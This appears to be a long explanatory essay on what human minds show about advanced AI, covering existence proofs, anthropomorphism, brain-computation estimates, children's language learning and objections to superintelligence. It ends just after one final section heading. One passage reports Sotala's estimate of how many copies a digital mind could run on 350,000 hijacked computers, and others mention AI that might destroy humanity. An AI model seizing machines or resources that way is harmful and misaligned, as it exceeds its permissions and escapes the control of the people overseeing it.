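# Human cognition as evidence about advanced AI: what it proves possible, what introspection misses, and the risk of anthropomorphism

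## Three inferences from human minds to artificial ones

Humans can reason, plan and learn about almost any subject, and psychologists have studied these abilities for more than a century. Researchers call this breadth general intelligence. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, defines it as the capacity to acquire and use competences in any domain, given enough time and information. For most of the history of artificial intelligence (AI), humans were the only available example, so people reasoned from the human mind to work out what an advanced AI would be able to do, how it would work and what it would want.

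Much of this reasoning relies on three inferences. The inference from ability goes from what people can do to what is possible: people prove theorems and run companies, so some machine could too. The inference from introspection (observing one's own mind) goes from how thinking feels to how it works. For instance, a chess player feels a bold move come by intuition and concludes that nothing without intuition could find such moves. The inference from wants goes from human motives to an AI's: people resent ill-treatment and cling to life, so a sufficiently intelligent machine will too. All three rely on a single example, the human mind, but some need it to prove much more than others.

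### What one example proves

If one human mind has some property P, then the claim that no mind can have P is false. This does not show that all minds have P, that most do, or that the next mind somebody builds will.

In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, quantified this asymmetry by considering every mind that can be described in a trillion bits. There are roughly two to the power of a trillion such descriptions, so a claim about all of them has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one of them has some property has that many chances to be true. He advised against saying either that all minds do something or that none do. But the count is not a probability, because it gives a design that nobody will ever build the same weight as one that a company is building now. It rules out certainty about all possible minds, but it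 doesn't show what most of the minds that engineers actually build will be like.

The inference from ability needs only the weak claim that some mind has the ability. It also assumes that a computer can do what living tissue does, which some critics reject. The inference from wants needs a claim much closer to one about all minds. The inference from introspection holds only if the feeling is an accurate guide to the human mechanism and no other mechanism could do the same job.

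Flight is the usual illustration. Wilbur Wright recalled in a court deposition, which Smithsonian Education's *The Wright Brothers* reprints, that people had adopted human flight as "the standard of impossibility". He and his brother came to doubt this because, in the wording that the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Experiments of 1899* gives, creatures "of the most dissimilar bodily structures" flew every day. He listed insects, fishes, reptiles, birds and mammals. This is an existence proof: one real case of something, which shows that it is possible. A single bird would have been enough to prove that heavier-than-air flight is possible. It would not have proved that flyers need feathers, and bats and insects get by without them. (The National Wildlife Federation's *The Mystery of Flight* counts only birds, bats and insects as true fliers, which takes the fishes and reptiles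 off Wright's list and does his argument no harm.)

The brothers still learned from birds. In May 1900 Wilbur wrote to the engineer Octave Chanute that buzzards seemed to recover their balance by twisting the tips of their wings. The kite he had flown in Dayton the summer before banked in much the same way, by warping its wings so that one met the air at a steeper angle than the other. The brothers did not copy the flapping. A bird's wing provides lift as air moves over its curved surfaces and propulsion when it flaps, while an aeroplane uses curved wings for lift and an engine for propulsion. An aeroplane also lacks a bird's drives to nest and migrate.

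Someone who had seen only one kind of bird, and no other flyer, would struggle to tell which of its features were necessary for flight without a theory of aerodynamics. Intelligence has no comparable agreed theory. Bakshi, who accepts that the field works from "a sample of one", tries to identify the requirements of general intelligence with a test of necessity. A property counts only if a system without it would fail in some non-trivial class of domains, and only if at least two independent research traditions support it. Twenty-three candidates pass. But three of the four traditions, anthropology, law and economics, study human beings, and only the fourth is AI research, so agreement between traditions may reflect what people are like rather than what general intelligence requires.

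Research on consciousness has the same problem. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) argues that lists of indicators for judging whether an AI is conscious assume which features of the human case are essential and which are accidental. Features that are essential in humans may not be essential in AI. Consciousness and intelligence may seem to go together only because researchers chose markers of consciousness that respond to intelligence.

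### Why a billion people are not a billion cases

What billions of people have in common is not strong evidence about minds in general, because people are not independent cases. The psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides explain why in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (1990). A complex piece of mental machinery needs many genes working together, and sexual reproduction reshuffles the genes in every generation. If those genes differed much from person to person, hardly anybody would inherit a complete set.

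Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, considers a mechanism that depends on six genes, each carried independently by one person in ten. Only one person in a million would have all six, so natural selection could hardly favour the mechanism. Complex machinery has to evolve in steps, with each gene becoming nearly universal before selection strongly favours another that depends on it, so everyone ends up with some version of the whole. Tooby and Cosmides conclude that inherited differences between people are mostly differences of degree in the parts of a shared design.

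Readers of Yudkowsky's essay objected that this is too simple. They pointed out that selection can maintain several variants at once if each does best when rare, and that a gene can start to spread when only a fifth of the population has the gene it depends on. Both points are fair and leave room for more variety among people than the essay allows, but people still share the same ancestry.

In survey statistics, if any two members of a group of *n* resemble each other with correlation *ρ*, the group counts as about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent cases. A billion people therefore count as about two cases at a correlation of 0.5, and little more than one at 0.9. Nobody knows the correlation for a given trait across all kinds of mind, but it is presumably high for joy or fear, which appear in every known culture.

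Other animals provide some additional evidence. Crows and some non-primate mammals use tools, and *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) reports that key features of intelligence are spread across the animal tree, so the sample for those features is larger than one. But the full combination of human abilities has evolved only once, and *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (2021) reports no sign of it evolving in parallel in any living species.

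Some human features might also recur in minds with no human ancestry. Eyes, for example, have evolved repeatedly in separate lineages. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) suggests, while calling the idea speculative, that systems facing the same natural scenes and similar problems may have only a limited range of good solutions. If so, machines that have to see might come to resemble animals in how they see. The argument has to be made separately for each feature, and it is more plausible for vision than for jealousy because everything that sees faces the same problem.

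### A floor, not a ceiling

Human performance sets a lower bound on how much ability is possible, because humans already reach that level. Particular machines may fall far below it. Human performance does not by itself set an upper bound, which would be a level that nothing can exceed.

There are reasons to expect the highest possible level of cognitive ability to be well above the human level. Carlsmith (2022) observes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that the brain works under tight limits on cell count, energy, signal speed and memory. Other systems need not share all of these limits. Machines passed the best humans at calculation and many games long ago, so human ability is not the ceiling for those tasks.

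Arguments for a ceiling need premises of their own. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* proposes that the laws of physics may stop the human brain from evolving into an ever more powerful thinking machine. That would limit brains but not all minds, just as the strength of bone and muscle limits the size of birds but not of airliners. A bound on all minds would need something like the claim that the online essay *are human brains universal* tries to define, that a human brain can eventually learn any real-world subject that any other mind can learn. The claim would have to be true of humans and false of chimpanzees, and the essay acknowledges that it has no rigorous definition of it. Because the claim only requires that humans learn the subject "eventually", it also allows for a machine that learns in an afternoon what takes a person forty years, which would be far more capable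 in practice.

### Anthropomorphism, anthropocentric bias and mechanomorphism

*Anthropomorphism*, one way reasoning from the human case goes wrong, means attributing human traits to something without sufficient evidence that it has them. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares believe that advanced AI is likely to wipe out humanity, but they reject the argument that AIs will take revenge for having worked hard without pay. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they reply that a machine can be highly intelligent without the circuitry that produces vengefulness in people. Attributing resentment to a particular system would not be anthropomorphism if there were good evidence for it.

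*Anthropocentric bias* means judging a system incapable because it does not work, or fail, as a human would. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, imagine a model that has learned a general method of addition different from the one people use. It would be biased to say that this model cannot really add because its method is not ours, but not to say so of a giant table of memorized sums, which is useless for any sum it does not contain. The webcomic Dresden Codak's *Artificial Flight and Other Myths* (2010) satirizes the same bias using birds. Its avian expert doubts that anyone could ever rebuild the feathers "essential to flight", and artificial fliers are tested on whether they can pass for birds.

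Millière and Rathkopf accept that research has to start with humans, the only undisputed case of a mind that thinks with language, provided that human abilities guide what researchers look for and aren't treated as a list of what any mind must have. They also suspect that machine-learning researchers slipped into anthropocentric bias while trying to avoid anthropomorphism. These researchers readily ask whether a system that scores well lacks the ability being tested, but seldom ask whether one that scores badly has it.

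*Mechanomorphism* is the assumption that an AI must be rigid, literal and blind to consequences, like a stereotypical machine. One example is the picture of an AI that destroys humanity by carrying on with its task, without knowing that people wanted something else. An AI good enough at predicting the world to be that dangerous would know what its operators had meant, but this does not settle whether it would care. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* traces both anthropomorphism and mechanomorphism to the belief that a mind must work like a human one to work at all. That belief leads some people to conclude that a working system is humanlike, and others to conclude that a system that is not humanlike cannot really work.

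### How current AI assistants complicate the comparison

When Yudkowsky wrote about possible minds in 2008, an AI with broad abilities was hypothetical, and he could treat it as a mind with no human ancestry. Current assistants, such as Anthropic's Claude, have a known origin in human writing. Each is built on a large language model, which is a type of neural network. In pre-training, developers give the network the beginnings of documents (books, news articles, computer code, forum conversations) and adjust it until it predicts well how they continue.

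Training a network to continue text teaches it more than spelling and grammar. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that to continue a worked solution of 347 × 28, the network needs the method of long multiplication. To continue a story about a man who is asked to recommend a former colleague for a job he secretly wants himself, it needs some model of the man's motives. In post-training, developers adjust the network further, using dialogues between a user and an assistant, to make helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely.

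This history gives us reason to expect human traits in such a system, since it learned from an enormous record of people displaying them. Counting all possible minds is therefore less informative about it. But the same history makes humanlike talk weaker evidence of a humanlike interior. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies". It has no ancestors or body, and prediction of human text is enough to explain the words. When an assistant expresses frustration at a hard task, we can't tell from the words alone whether prediction is again the whole explanation or whether something inside the network plays part of the role that frustration plays in a person. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, find Claude strikingly human-like even though its network is very different from a brain and its training is quite unlike evolution or human learning.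 They think of the assistant as a character that the network has learned to simulate, but are unsure how complete that account is.

Language models are therefore an awkward second case to compare with humans. If a model shares a trait with people, any intelligence may need that trait, or the model may just have picked it up from human text. Differences are easier to interpret. If even one model does a job as well as a person while lacking some feature of human thought, that is enough to prove the job does not require that feature.

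## Human abilities as proof of what is possible, and at what cost

A bird proves not only that flight is possible but that it is possible on the energy in a few grams of seed. The human brain likewise limits how much energy, computation and experience thinking can require. In steps, the argument runs:

1. A human brain can do some task, such as proving a theorem.
2. It does the task on limited resources: about 20 watts of power, a finite amount of computation, and the experience of part of one lifetime.
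3. The brain is a physical system that works by ordinary physics.
4. So some physical system can do the task on those resources.
5. A computer could carry out whatever operations in the brain matter to the task.
6. So a computer could do the task too, given enough computing power and the right program.

Only someone who thinks the mind is more than physical would dispute the first four steps. They add a ceiling on cost to the floor on ability: the smallest possible budget for the task is no bigger than the brain's. The ceiling applies to learning as well. Thirty years at 20 watts comes to about 5,300 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an average American home uses in six months, and on that much energy a newborn's brain can become a surgeon's. (The sum leaves out the rest of the body, the teachers, and the evolution that produced the newborn.)

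Step 5 is more contentious, because a brain running on 20 watts doesn't show that silicon could do the same work on 20 watts. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge you know is steel. You can study the steel bridge and work out that 100,000 bricks would certainly do the same job, but you still won't know the smallest number that would.

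### One brain or eight billion

The argument so far covers one brain doing one task. It does not show that a single machine could match the best surgeon, the best programmer and the best cellist, because no brain has ever matched all three. *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022), an analysis by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, illustrates the difficulty with a hypothetical case. If each brain could hold only the information for one career, a machine that could do any career would need far more storage than a brain, and might cost far more to run.

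To cover groups, the argument has to treat humanity as the system and count only the labour of the person who does each job. Counted this way, as AI Impacts puts it, the whole collection of human brains is a system that can do any task as well as the most proficient human, at the price of human labour. Keeping the whole system going takes far more. Eight billion brains at 20 watts each use 160 gigawatts, and people also need food, sleep and schooling. Achievements that took many people, such as the Moon landings, prove only what a large organisation with libraries and decades of accumulated engineering can do, so the upper limit on the resources needed is the organisation's budget, not one engineer's.

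Current language models weaken the worry that one mind can master only one profession. The same network can answer questions about contract law and organic chemistry, which suggests that people specialise more because their lives are short than because a single mind can't hold more.

### Adding speed, copies and freedom from sleep

If a computer can do human-level thinking at all, well-understood facts about computers imply that they can exceed human performance using only kinds of thinking that humans already do. A faster computer can do the same thinking faster, two computers can do twice as much of it, and neither needs sleep.

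Yudkowsky and Soares work through an example of the speed advantage in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, another page of the supplement to their book. A transistor can switch billions of times a second. The fastest neurons, on their figures, fire about a hundred times a second, each time sending an electrical pulse (a spike) to other neurons. Take one billion switchings a second and allow a thousand of them, one after another, for the work of each spike. Then

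10⁹ ÷ (10³ × 10²) = 10⁴,

so the digital mind thinks 10,000 times faster than a person. In a day it would get through about 27 years of thought.

The figure of a hundred spikes a second is the easiest to check. Carlsmith estimates that the average neuron fires only 0.1 to 1 times a second. Using that rate would raise the factor to a million or more, but it is a poor guide to how finely a machine would have to divide up time, because a neuron that fires once a second can still respond to its inputs within milliseconds. If events a millisecond apart matter, the machine needs a thousand steps for each second of brain activity instead of a hundred, and the factor falls to 1,000, which would still let a mind live through nearly three years in a day.

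The thousand switchings per spike cover only transmitting the pulse. Yudkowsky and Soares say that they leave out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires, and that scientists have no agreed figure for it. They would be surprised if this computation needed a chain of much more than a thousand switchings, since brains do most of their work in parallel.

A bigger gap lies between the example and any existing machine. In the example, every neuron has its own circuits, all running at once. Real computers share their circuits among many calculations, so the total amount of arithmetic matters as well as the speed of each step. If a brain's work takes 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is Carlsmith's central estimate, then running it 10,000 times faster takes 10¹⁹. That is 25 times the capacity of Fugaku, the Japanese supercomputer that cost about a billion dollars. The example was offered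 as evidence about what physics allows, and it is good evidence of that, but it is much weaker evidence about what a company's data centre could do.

More processors do not always mean more speed either. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, brings in Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing. If a fraction *f* of a job can run in parallel and the rest has to run in sequence, then *n* processors speed the job up by a factor of

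1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*).

With *f* at 99 per cent, a million processors give a speed-up of only about 100. The spare capacity could still be used to consider more possibilities at once. Small advantages in speed also add up, since a mind 10 per cent faster than its rivals gains more than a month of extra thinking every year.

Copying is the least speculative of the advantages, because AI companies already do it. A trained network is a file of numbers, and any computer with enough memory can run another instance. A human worker takes nine months to gestate and two or three decades to raise and train, and Sotala cites a cost of $216,000 to $252,000 for the first 18 years in the United States. He also estimates how many copies of itself a digital mind could run on hijacked computers. He assumes that it takes over 350,000 machines, as many as the largest criminal networks of the time, that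 each is a hundred times as powerful as a personal computer of 2012, and that the mind needs 10¹³ operations a second. This gives 12,000 copies. At 10¹⁵ operations a second it would be 120, so the estimate depends heavily on how much computation the brain is assumed to perform.

Making a thousand copies of a mediocre chemist multiplies the amount of work done at that level of skill, but it raises the level only if the copies can divide up a problem, check each other's work or pass on what each has learned. Sotala thinks digital minds could pass skills on directly, so that once one mastered a subject, all the others would know it too. This works only if the skill can be separated from the rest of the mind. He also suggests that although a digital copy of a human brain would presumably tire as people do, its operators could save it while it was rested and restore that version whenever it tired.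 An AI designed from scratch might never need the capacity for boredom.

### How much computation a brain does

Carlsmith's full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), estimates the computation in step 2 in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) per second. He consulted more than 30 experts. His four methods give the following ranges.

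| Method | Starting point | FLOP/s for a whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Signals passing between neurons | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Functional (retina) | An early estimate for detecting edges and motion | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Functional (retina) | Neural networks that predict the retina's output | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Functional (visual cortex) | A neural network that classifies images | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
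| Limit | 20 watts and the least energy that erasing a bit can take | about 7 × 10²¹ at most |
| Communication | Traffic between neurons, compared with supercomputers | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith relies most on the mechanistic method. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between them. If each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, then between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses every second. Simple models need about one operation to capture the effect of each arrival, and he allows up to a hundred in case the process is more complicated. That gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. The same range covers various models of when a neuron fires, at up to a million operations a second per neuron. The estimate also assumes that learning fits within this range and that the brain's other signals, such as slower chemical ones, add little. A much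 more demanding model of a neuron would raise the total to about 10²¹.

The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already approximate. One image-classifying network needs about 10⁹ operations per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that pace takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. To scale this up to the whole brain, Carlsmith has to guess what share of the brain does comparable work and how much more computing the network would need to see as well as a person. His middle guesses, which he calls "very made-up", are 0.01 to 0.1 per cent and a factor of 100, which give 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Estimates based on the retina vary even more widely, spanning eight powers of ten.

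The limit method relies on Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At 20 watts, an ideal computer could erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If each operation erased one bit, it could perform at most that many operations a second. This isn't a strict upper bound on what matching a brain requires, because the brain's operations need not resemble a computer's, and in theory very complicated calculations can erase very few bits. Several of the experts nevertheless told Carlsmith they were confident that the true requirement is far lower.

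The communication method, which he did not examine in detail, compares the traffic between neurons with the traffic inside computers. The figure in the table comes from AI Impacts. Another estimate, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is 10¹⁴ or less.

Carlsmith concludes that, with the right software, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain. He sees less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. These are one philosopher's judgements after reading widely, and he admits that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures. His figures estimate how much computing power would be enough, but the most efficient program for a task might work nothing like a brain and need much less.

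By this standard, computing power is no longer the obvious obstacle. In 2020 a V100, a processor that cost about $10,000, performed up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and the Fugaku supercomputer performed 4 × 10¹⁷. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ at the low numerical precision that neural networks tolerate. It draws up to 700 watts, 35 times as much as a brain. If Carlsmith's central figure is right, engineers are still far from matching the brain's energy use.

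A brain-like program would need memory as well as arithmetic. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, whose brain simulation Carlsmith mentions, would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of all its synapses. He did not have that much memory, so his program had to rebuild the simulated anatomy at every time step.

### Running a mind and producing one

The estimates above are for running a fully developed mind, and producing one takes far more computation. One image classifier in Carlsmith's report needs about 10¹⁰ operations to label a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. The program AlphaGo Zero played about five million games against itself to learn the board game Go.

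The closest human equivalent of an AI training run is childhood and education. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so if the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 10²⁴ in that time. The supercomputer Fugaku could perform that many in a month. But this estimate applies only if someone already knows how to build a system that learns as a newborn does, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce newborns.

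Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimate how much computing power it would take to repeat evolution's search for intelligence. They estimate that about 10²⁵ neurons are alive at any time, most of them in insects. Simulating them all through a billion years of evolution, in one year of computing, would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. (The low end may be an error, since the figures they give for it multiply to about 10³⁴.) The most powerful supercomputer of the time reached 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Engineers could avoid much of this computation, because natural selection also acts on traits such as immune systems, and evolution keeps producing mutations that have proved fatal many times before. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would reduce the computation by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵.

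A mind might therefore take few resources to run, a manageable amount to educate, and an enormous amount to find by blind search. The human brain sets an upper bound only on what the first two require.

### A hundred million words

People also learn from far less language than machines do. Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, estimate that a child receives 10⁷ to 10⁸ words of language input during early development, while modern language models train on 10¹² to 10¹³. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) equates 10 million words with the input of the first two to five years of life, and 100 million with that of roughly the first twelve.

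Recent models are at the upper end of the machine range. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives about 12 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for the model's main training. *Motif 3* (2026) gives 12.5 trillion, which would be more than 15 trillion if counted with other models' methods of splitting up text. Tokens and words are not quite the same unit, but the difference hardly matters when 12.5 trillion is 125,000 times the 100 million words that *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) gives for a 13-year-old. That paper describes the gap as "three to four orders of magnitude", but its own figure of 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3 gives a ratio of 150,000, which is more than five orders of magnitude. Reading a book a week for fifty years adds perhaps 260 million words to a person's total, which still leaves the ratio in the tens of thousands.

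Children show that a system can acquire fluent language and a broad working knowledge of the world from about 10⁸ words, provided it also has whatever else a child has. People disagree about how much those other advantages contribute. Children see, touch things, and talk with people who respond to them. Sight alone cannot explain why they need so few words, because children born blind also learn to talk. Evolution also gives children a head start, but the genome limits its size. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, which at two bits each is roughly 750 megabytes, far too little to store a library. Children must therefore inherit mostly a way of learning and some initial wiring.

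Training models on amounts of language closer to what a child hears shows where current methods fall short. Feng and colleagues trained small language models on transcripts of home recordings from 20 English-speaking families, then had them choose between pairs of sentences, where guessing scores 50 per cent. With about 142,000 tokens, the average for one family, a small version of GPT-2 scored 55 per cent on grammar. With all 2.8 million tokens, it scored 67 per cent. On basic knowledge of the world, it stayed at 50 per cent however much of the data it had. The transcripts hold only a fraction of what a child hears, so the comparison with children is not a fair one. Still, the results fit the idea that a small model trained on words alone learns grammar sooner than it learns what the words are about.

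Entrants in the BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition, now work on this problem. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes the competition's engineering aim as finding training methods that need less data, which could also make large models cheaper to train. In the 2026 edition, according to *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), entrants in the main English track may use a collection of at most 100 million words and train their model on at most a billion words in total, counting repeats, which allows ten passes through a full-sized collection. Both limits are a tenth as large in the smaller track.

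Children learn from far less language than current models do, which shows that better ways of learning from scarce language exist. It doesn't show whether children's advantage comes from a different learning rule, richer senses, conversation, or the wiring present at birth. A machine can also be capable without learning as efficiently as a child. Current models do it with enormous amounts of text, and would need less if someone found out how children learn.

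### Whether blind evolution shows that engineers can do it

The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec argue that human evolution shows human-level AI is feasible as well as possible. They reason that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do the same, probably before long.

Shulman and Bostrom object that this overlooks an observation selection effect. Whether intelligence evolves easily on most planets with life or appears on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, everyone who can ask the question lives on a planet where it evolved. We therefore seem unable to infer from our own existence which case is real. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still treats this as the core problem with the argument.

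How serious the problem is depends on how we should reason from the fact that we exist, which philosophers have not settled. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the question with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms and have to work out how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

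Under the *Self-Sampling Assumption*, you reason as if you were randomly chosen from all observers who exist. Everyone in the heads world is in the first ten rooms, but only one in a hundred people in the tails world is, so learning that you are in one of those rooms makes heads a hundred times as likely. The *Self-Indication Assumption* adds that your existence is already evidence for worlds with more people. That makes tails a hundred times as likely before you learn your room number, and the two effects cancel out.

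When applied to evolution, the Self-Indication Assumption overwhelmingly favors the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be vastly more observers. Shulman and Bostrom warn that some people will object to learning so much about biology from armchair reasoning. The assumption also makes it certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, as long as one initially gives that idea a nonzero probability.

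All observers will find that intelligence evolved on their planet, so people who accept only the Self-Sampling Assumption have to look for evidence that observers are not guaranteed to find. One such piece of evidence is that clever animals evolved outside our own line of descent. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, and octopuses evolved memory, visual communication and tool use separately. Crows and elephants, which split from our line about 300 million and 100 million years ago, are also impressively clever. This counts against the idea that evolving brains like theirs from the first nervous systems required great luck.

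The evidence has gaps. Nervous systems evolved only once, so that step may have depended on luck. Octopus intelligence may also rely on a design that could never develop into human-like intelligence, much as a chess program cannot develop into a general thinker.

The timing of evolution provides a second clue. A step in evolution is hard if it would be expected to take longer than the whole period in which Earth can support life. The chance of completing *n* hard steps by time *t* is proportional to *tⁿ*. Earth took about 4.5 billion years to produce humans and has roughly 1.1 billion habitable years left, so we arrived about 80 per cent of the way through. If there were seven hard steps, 0.8⁷, or 21 per cent, of the planets that completed them while habitable would do so this early. With 20 hard steps the share would be about 1 per cent, and with 100 it would be about one in five billion.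 Our arrival time therefore makes hundreds of hard steps very unlikely. There could still be a few, and even one could be hard enough to make intelligence extremely rare.

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* challenges the assumptions behind this calculation, drawing on how life and Earth's surface environment evolved together. It proposes that the evolution of something like humans was more predictable than the model implies. If that is right, the calculation is no longer convincing, but the argument it was used to support becomes stronger.

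Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects "do not cripple the evolutionary argument", though it is weaker than its supporters thought. The argument also assumes that engineers can solve the problems evolution can solve, and evidence for that has to come from the history of engineering, not from biology.

### Is "smarter than humans" a meaningful idea?

Some critics accept that machines can do what people do, but deny that machines could be smarter in any general sense. Kevin Kelly argues this in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), an essay on his site The Technium. He argues that intelligence is a bundle of many abilities, and that no single scale ranks a parrot, a dolphin and a gorilla. Squirrels remember where they left thousands of acorns, which no person could do. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, and adds that every design involves trade-offs, so specialised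 minds will always outperform a general one.

He is right that intelligence has many dimensions, but his conclusion does not follow. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), gives the example of baseball, where playing centre field takes the separate skills of running, throwing and hitting, yet every major-league centre fielder is better than its author at all three. A player who is better at every skill is better overall, even if no single scale measures them all. Yudkowsky and Soares make a looser comparison in *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, noting that animal intelligence is not one quantity either, yet humans still far outdo chimpanzees. The squirrels show that a species can be far ahead in practice without being better on every dimension.

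AI Impacts defines superhuman AI as a set of systems that together match people at virtually all tasks and far surpass them at some. A general system that uses a calculator for arithmetic fits that definition. Kelly's point about trade-offs would matter if a superhuman AI had to be one mind with one way of thinking. Kelly also expected that no AI would be general purpose, which looks much less plausible now that a single language model can write software, translate Korean and explain a blood test.

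Kelly has a separate objection to step 5 of the existence argument. He says that any computer can in theory imitate any other, but only with unlimited time and memory. In practice, he argues, the material matters, and only something like living tissue could think in a very human way at a useful speed. He may be right about reproducing human thought in detail. But the existence argument requires only that the computer do the same tasks, by whatever means, and Carlsmith's estimates are for doing them in real time. Kelly would have a strong case on cost if the true requirement were 10²¹ FLOP/s, because running one such mind would take 2,500 Fugakus, but his case is weak if the requirement is 10¹⁵.

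### Are humans already near the useful limit?

Kelly also asks why humans could not already be at the maximum. On some tasks we are. AI Impacts points out that people can play noughts and crosses perfectly, and that nothing could do much better than a person at choosing lunch from a menu or writing down a phone number. A machine could still do these things faster or more cheaply. On harder tasks, nothing marks the human level as the maximum.

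Human history gives another reason to doubt that human intelligence is near the maximum possible. People built cities and developed sciences within a few hundred thousand years of the species' appearance, which is quick by evolutionary standards. If civilisation starts soon after a species becomes intelligent enough for it, the first species to build one should be close to the minimum intelligence required. This argument is suggestive at best, since language or dense populations may have triggered civilisation, rather than a threshold of intelligence.

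Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* presents a more careful version of the objection, based on the limits of prediction, before answering it. Much of the value of intelligence comes from foreseeing the results of actions, but the world limits how far ahead anyone can see. In weather forecasting, small errors in the initial measurements grow until they make the forecast useless. If those errors double every two days, extending an accurate forecast by ten days requires initial measurements 32 times as accurate, and extending it by twenty days requires measurements 1,024 times as accurate. Human societies may be as hard to predict as the weather, in which case a far more intelligent forecaster might see only slightly further than we do.

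Sotala accepts the limits but replies that nothing shows humans are close to them. His review of research on expertise supports him more clearly in some fields than in others. Weather forecasters and chess masters become very good because they face the same kind of problem repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. Stock brokers and parole officers do badly by comparison, partly because they get little useful feedback. Their poor performance may also partly reflect how hard the outcomes are to predict, but a machine that learned from the same scarce feedback would share part of their handicap, however fast it ran.

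Kelly also criticizes what he calls "thinkism," the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. Experiments on cells have to wait for the cells to grow, and physicists who were a thousand times smarter would still need a particle collider to learn anything new about particles. By Amdahl's law, if a tenth of a research project consists of waiting for experiments, a mind that thinks 10,000 times faster finishes the project only about ten times sooner. Such a mind might also design better experiments and need fewer of them, which would help more than raw speed. Experimental delays are large in some fields and limit how quickly a superior mind could get results, but they don't show that such a mind is impossible.

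### Why the argument gives no date and no method

An existence proof shows that something is possible, but not when or whether anyone will build it. AI Impacts illustrates the difference between possible and feasible with Niagara Falls. The exact pattern of water that went over the falls in the last ten minutes is possible, since it just occurred, but nobody could reproduce it on purpose. AI Impacts does not expect intelligence to be so hard to reproduce, presumably because many different arrangements of matter would be intelligent. People also make new human brains all the time by having children, but they do so without understanding how brains work, so this doesn't show that they can design a mind.

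Earlier forecasters, including Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, predicted human-level AI by estimating when computers would match the brain's computing power, and gave further arguments that the software would follow. The years since Carlsmith's report show that software can lag behind hardware. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, then ten V100s costing about $100,000 could have run a human-level mind in 2020, but nobody had the software for one. Sotala observes that if the software comes late, suitable hardware will already be widespread, so the first digital minds could run fast, or in large numbers, almost at once.

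Evolution is the only process shown to produce human intelligence, and Shulman and Bostrom estimate that literally rerunning it would take at least 10³¹ FLOP/s. Copying a particular brain in working detail would take less computing power. Sotala cites an estimate of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s for running such a copy, though someone would first have to scan the brain. Engineers who take neither route have to find a new design, as the Wright brothers did for the airplane, and the brain's existence doesn't show how long that will take.

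## How machine performance has compared with the human range

The brain's existence does not show when machines will match people at any task, but machines have now competed with people at enough tasks to provide some dates. The human range on a task runs from a beginner's results to those of the best person alive. The record of how machines entered, crossed and left this range bears on the common claims that what people can do predicts what machines will come to do, and that machines will fail where people have always failed.

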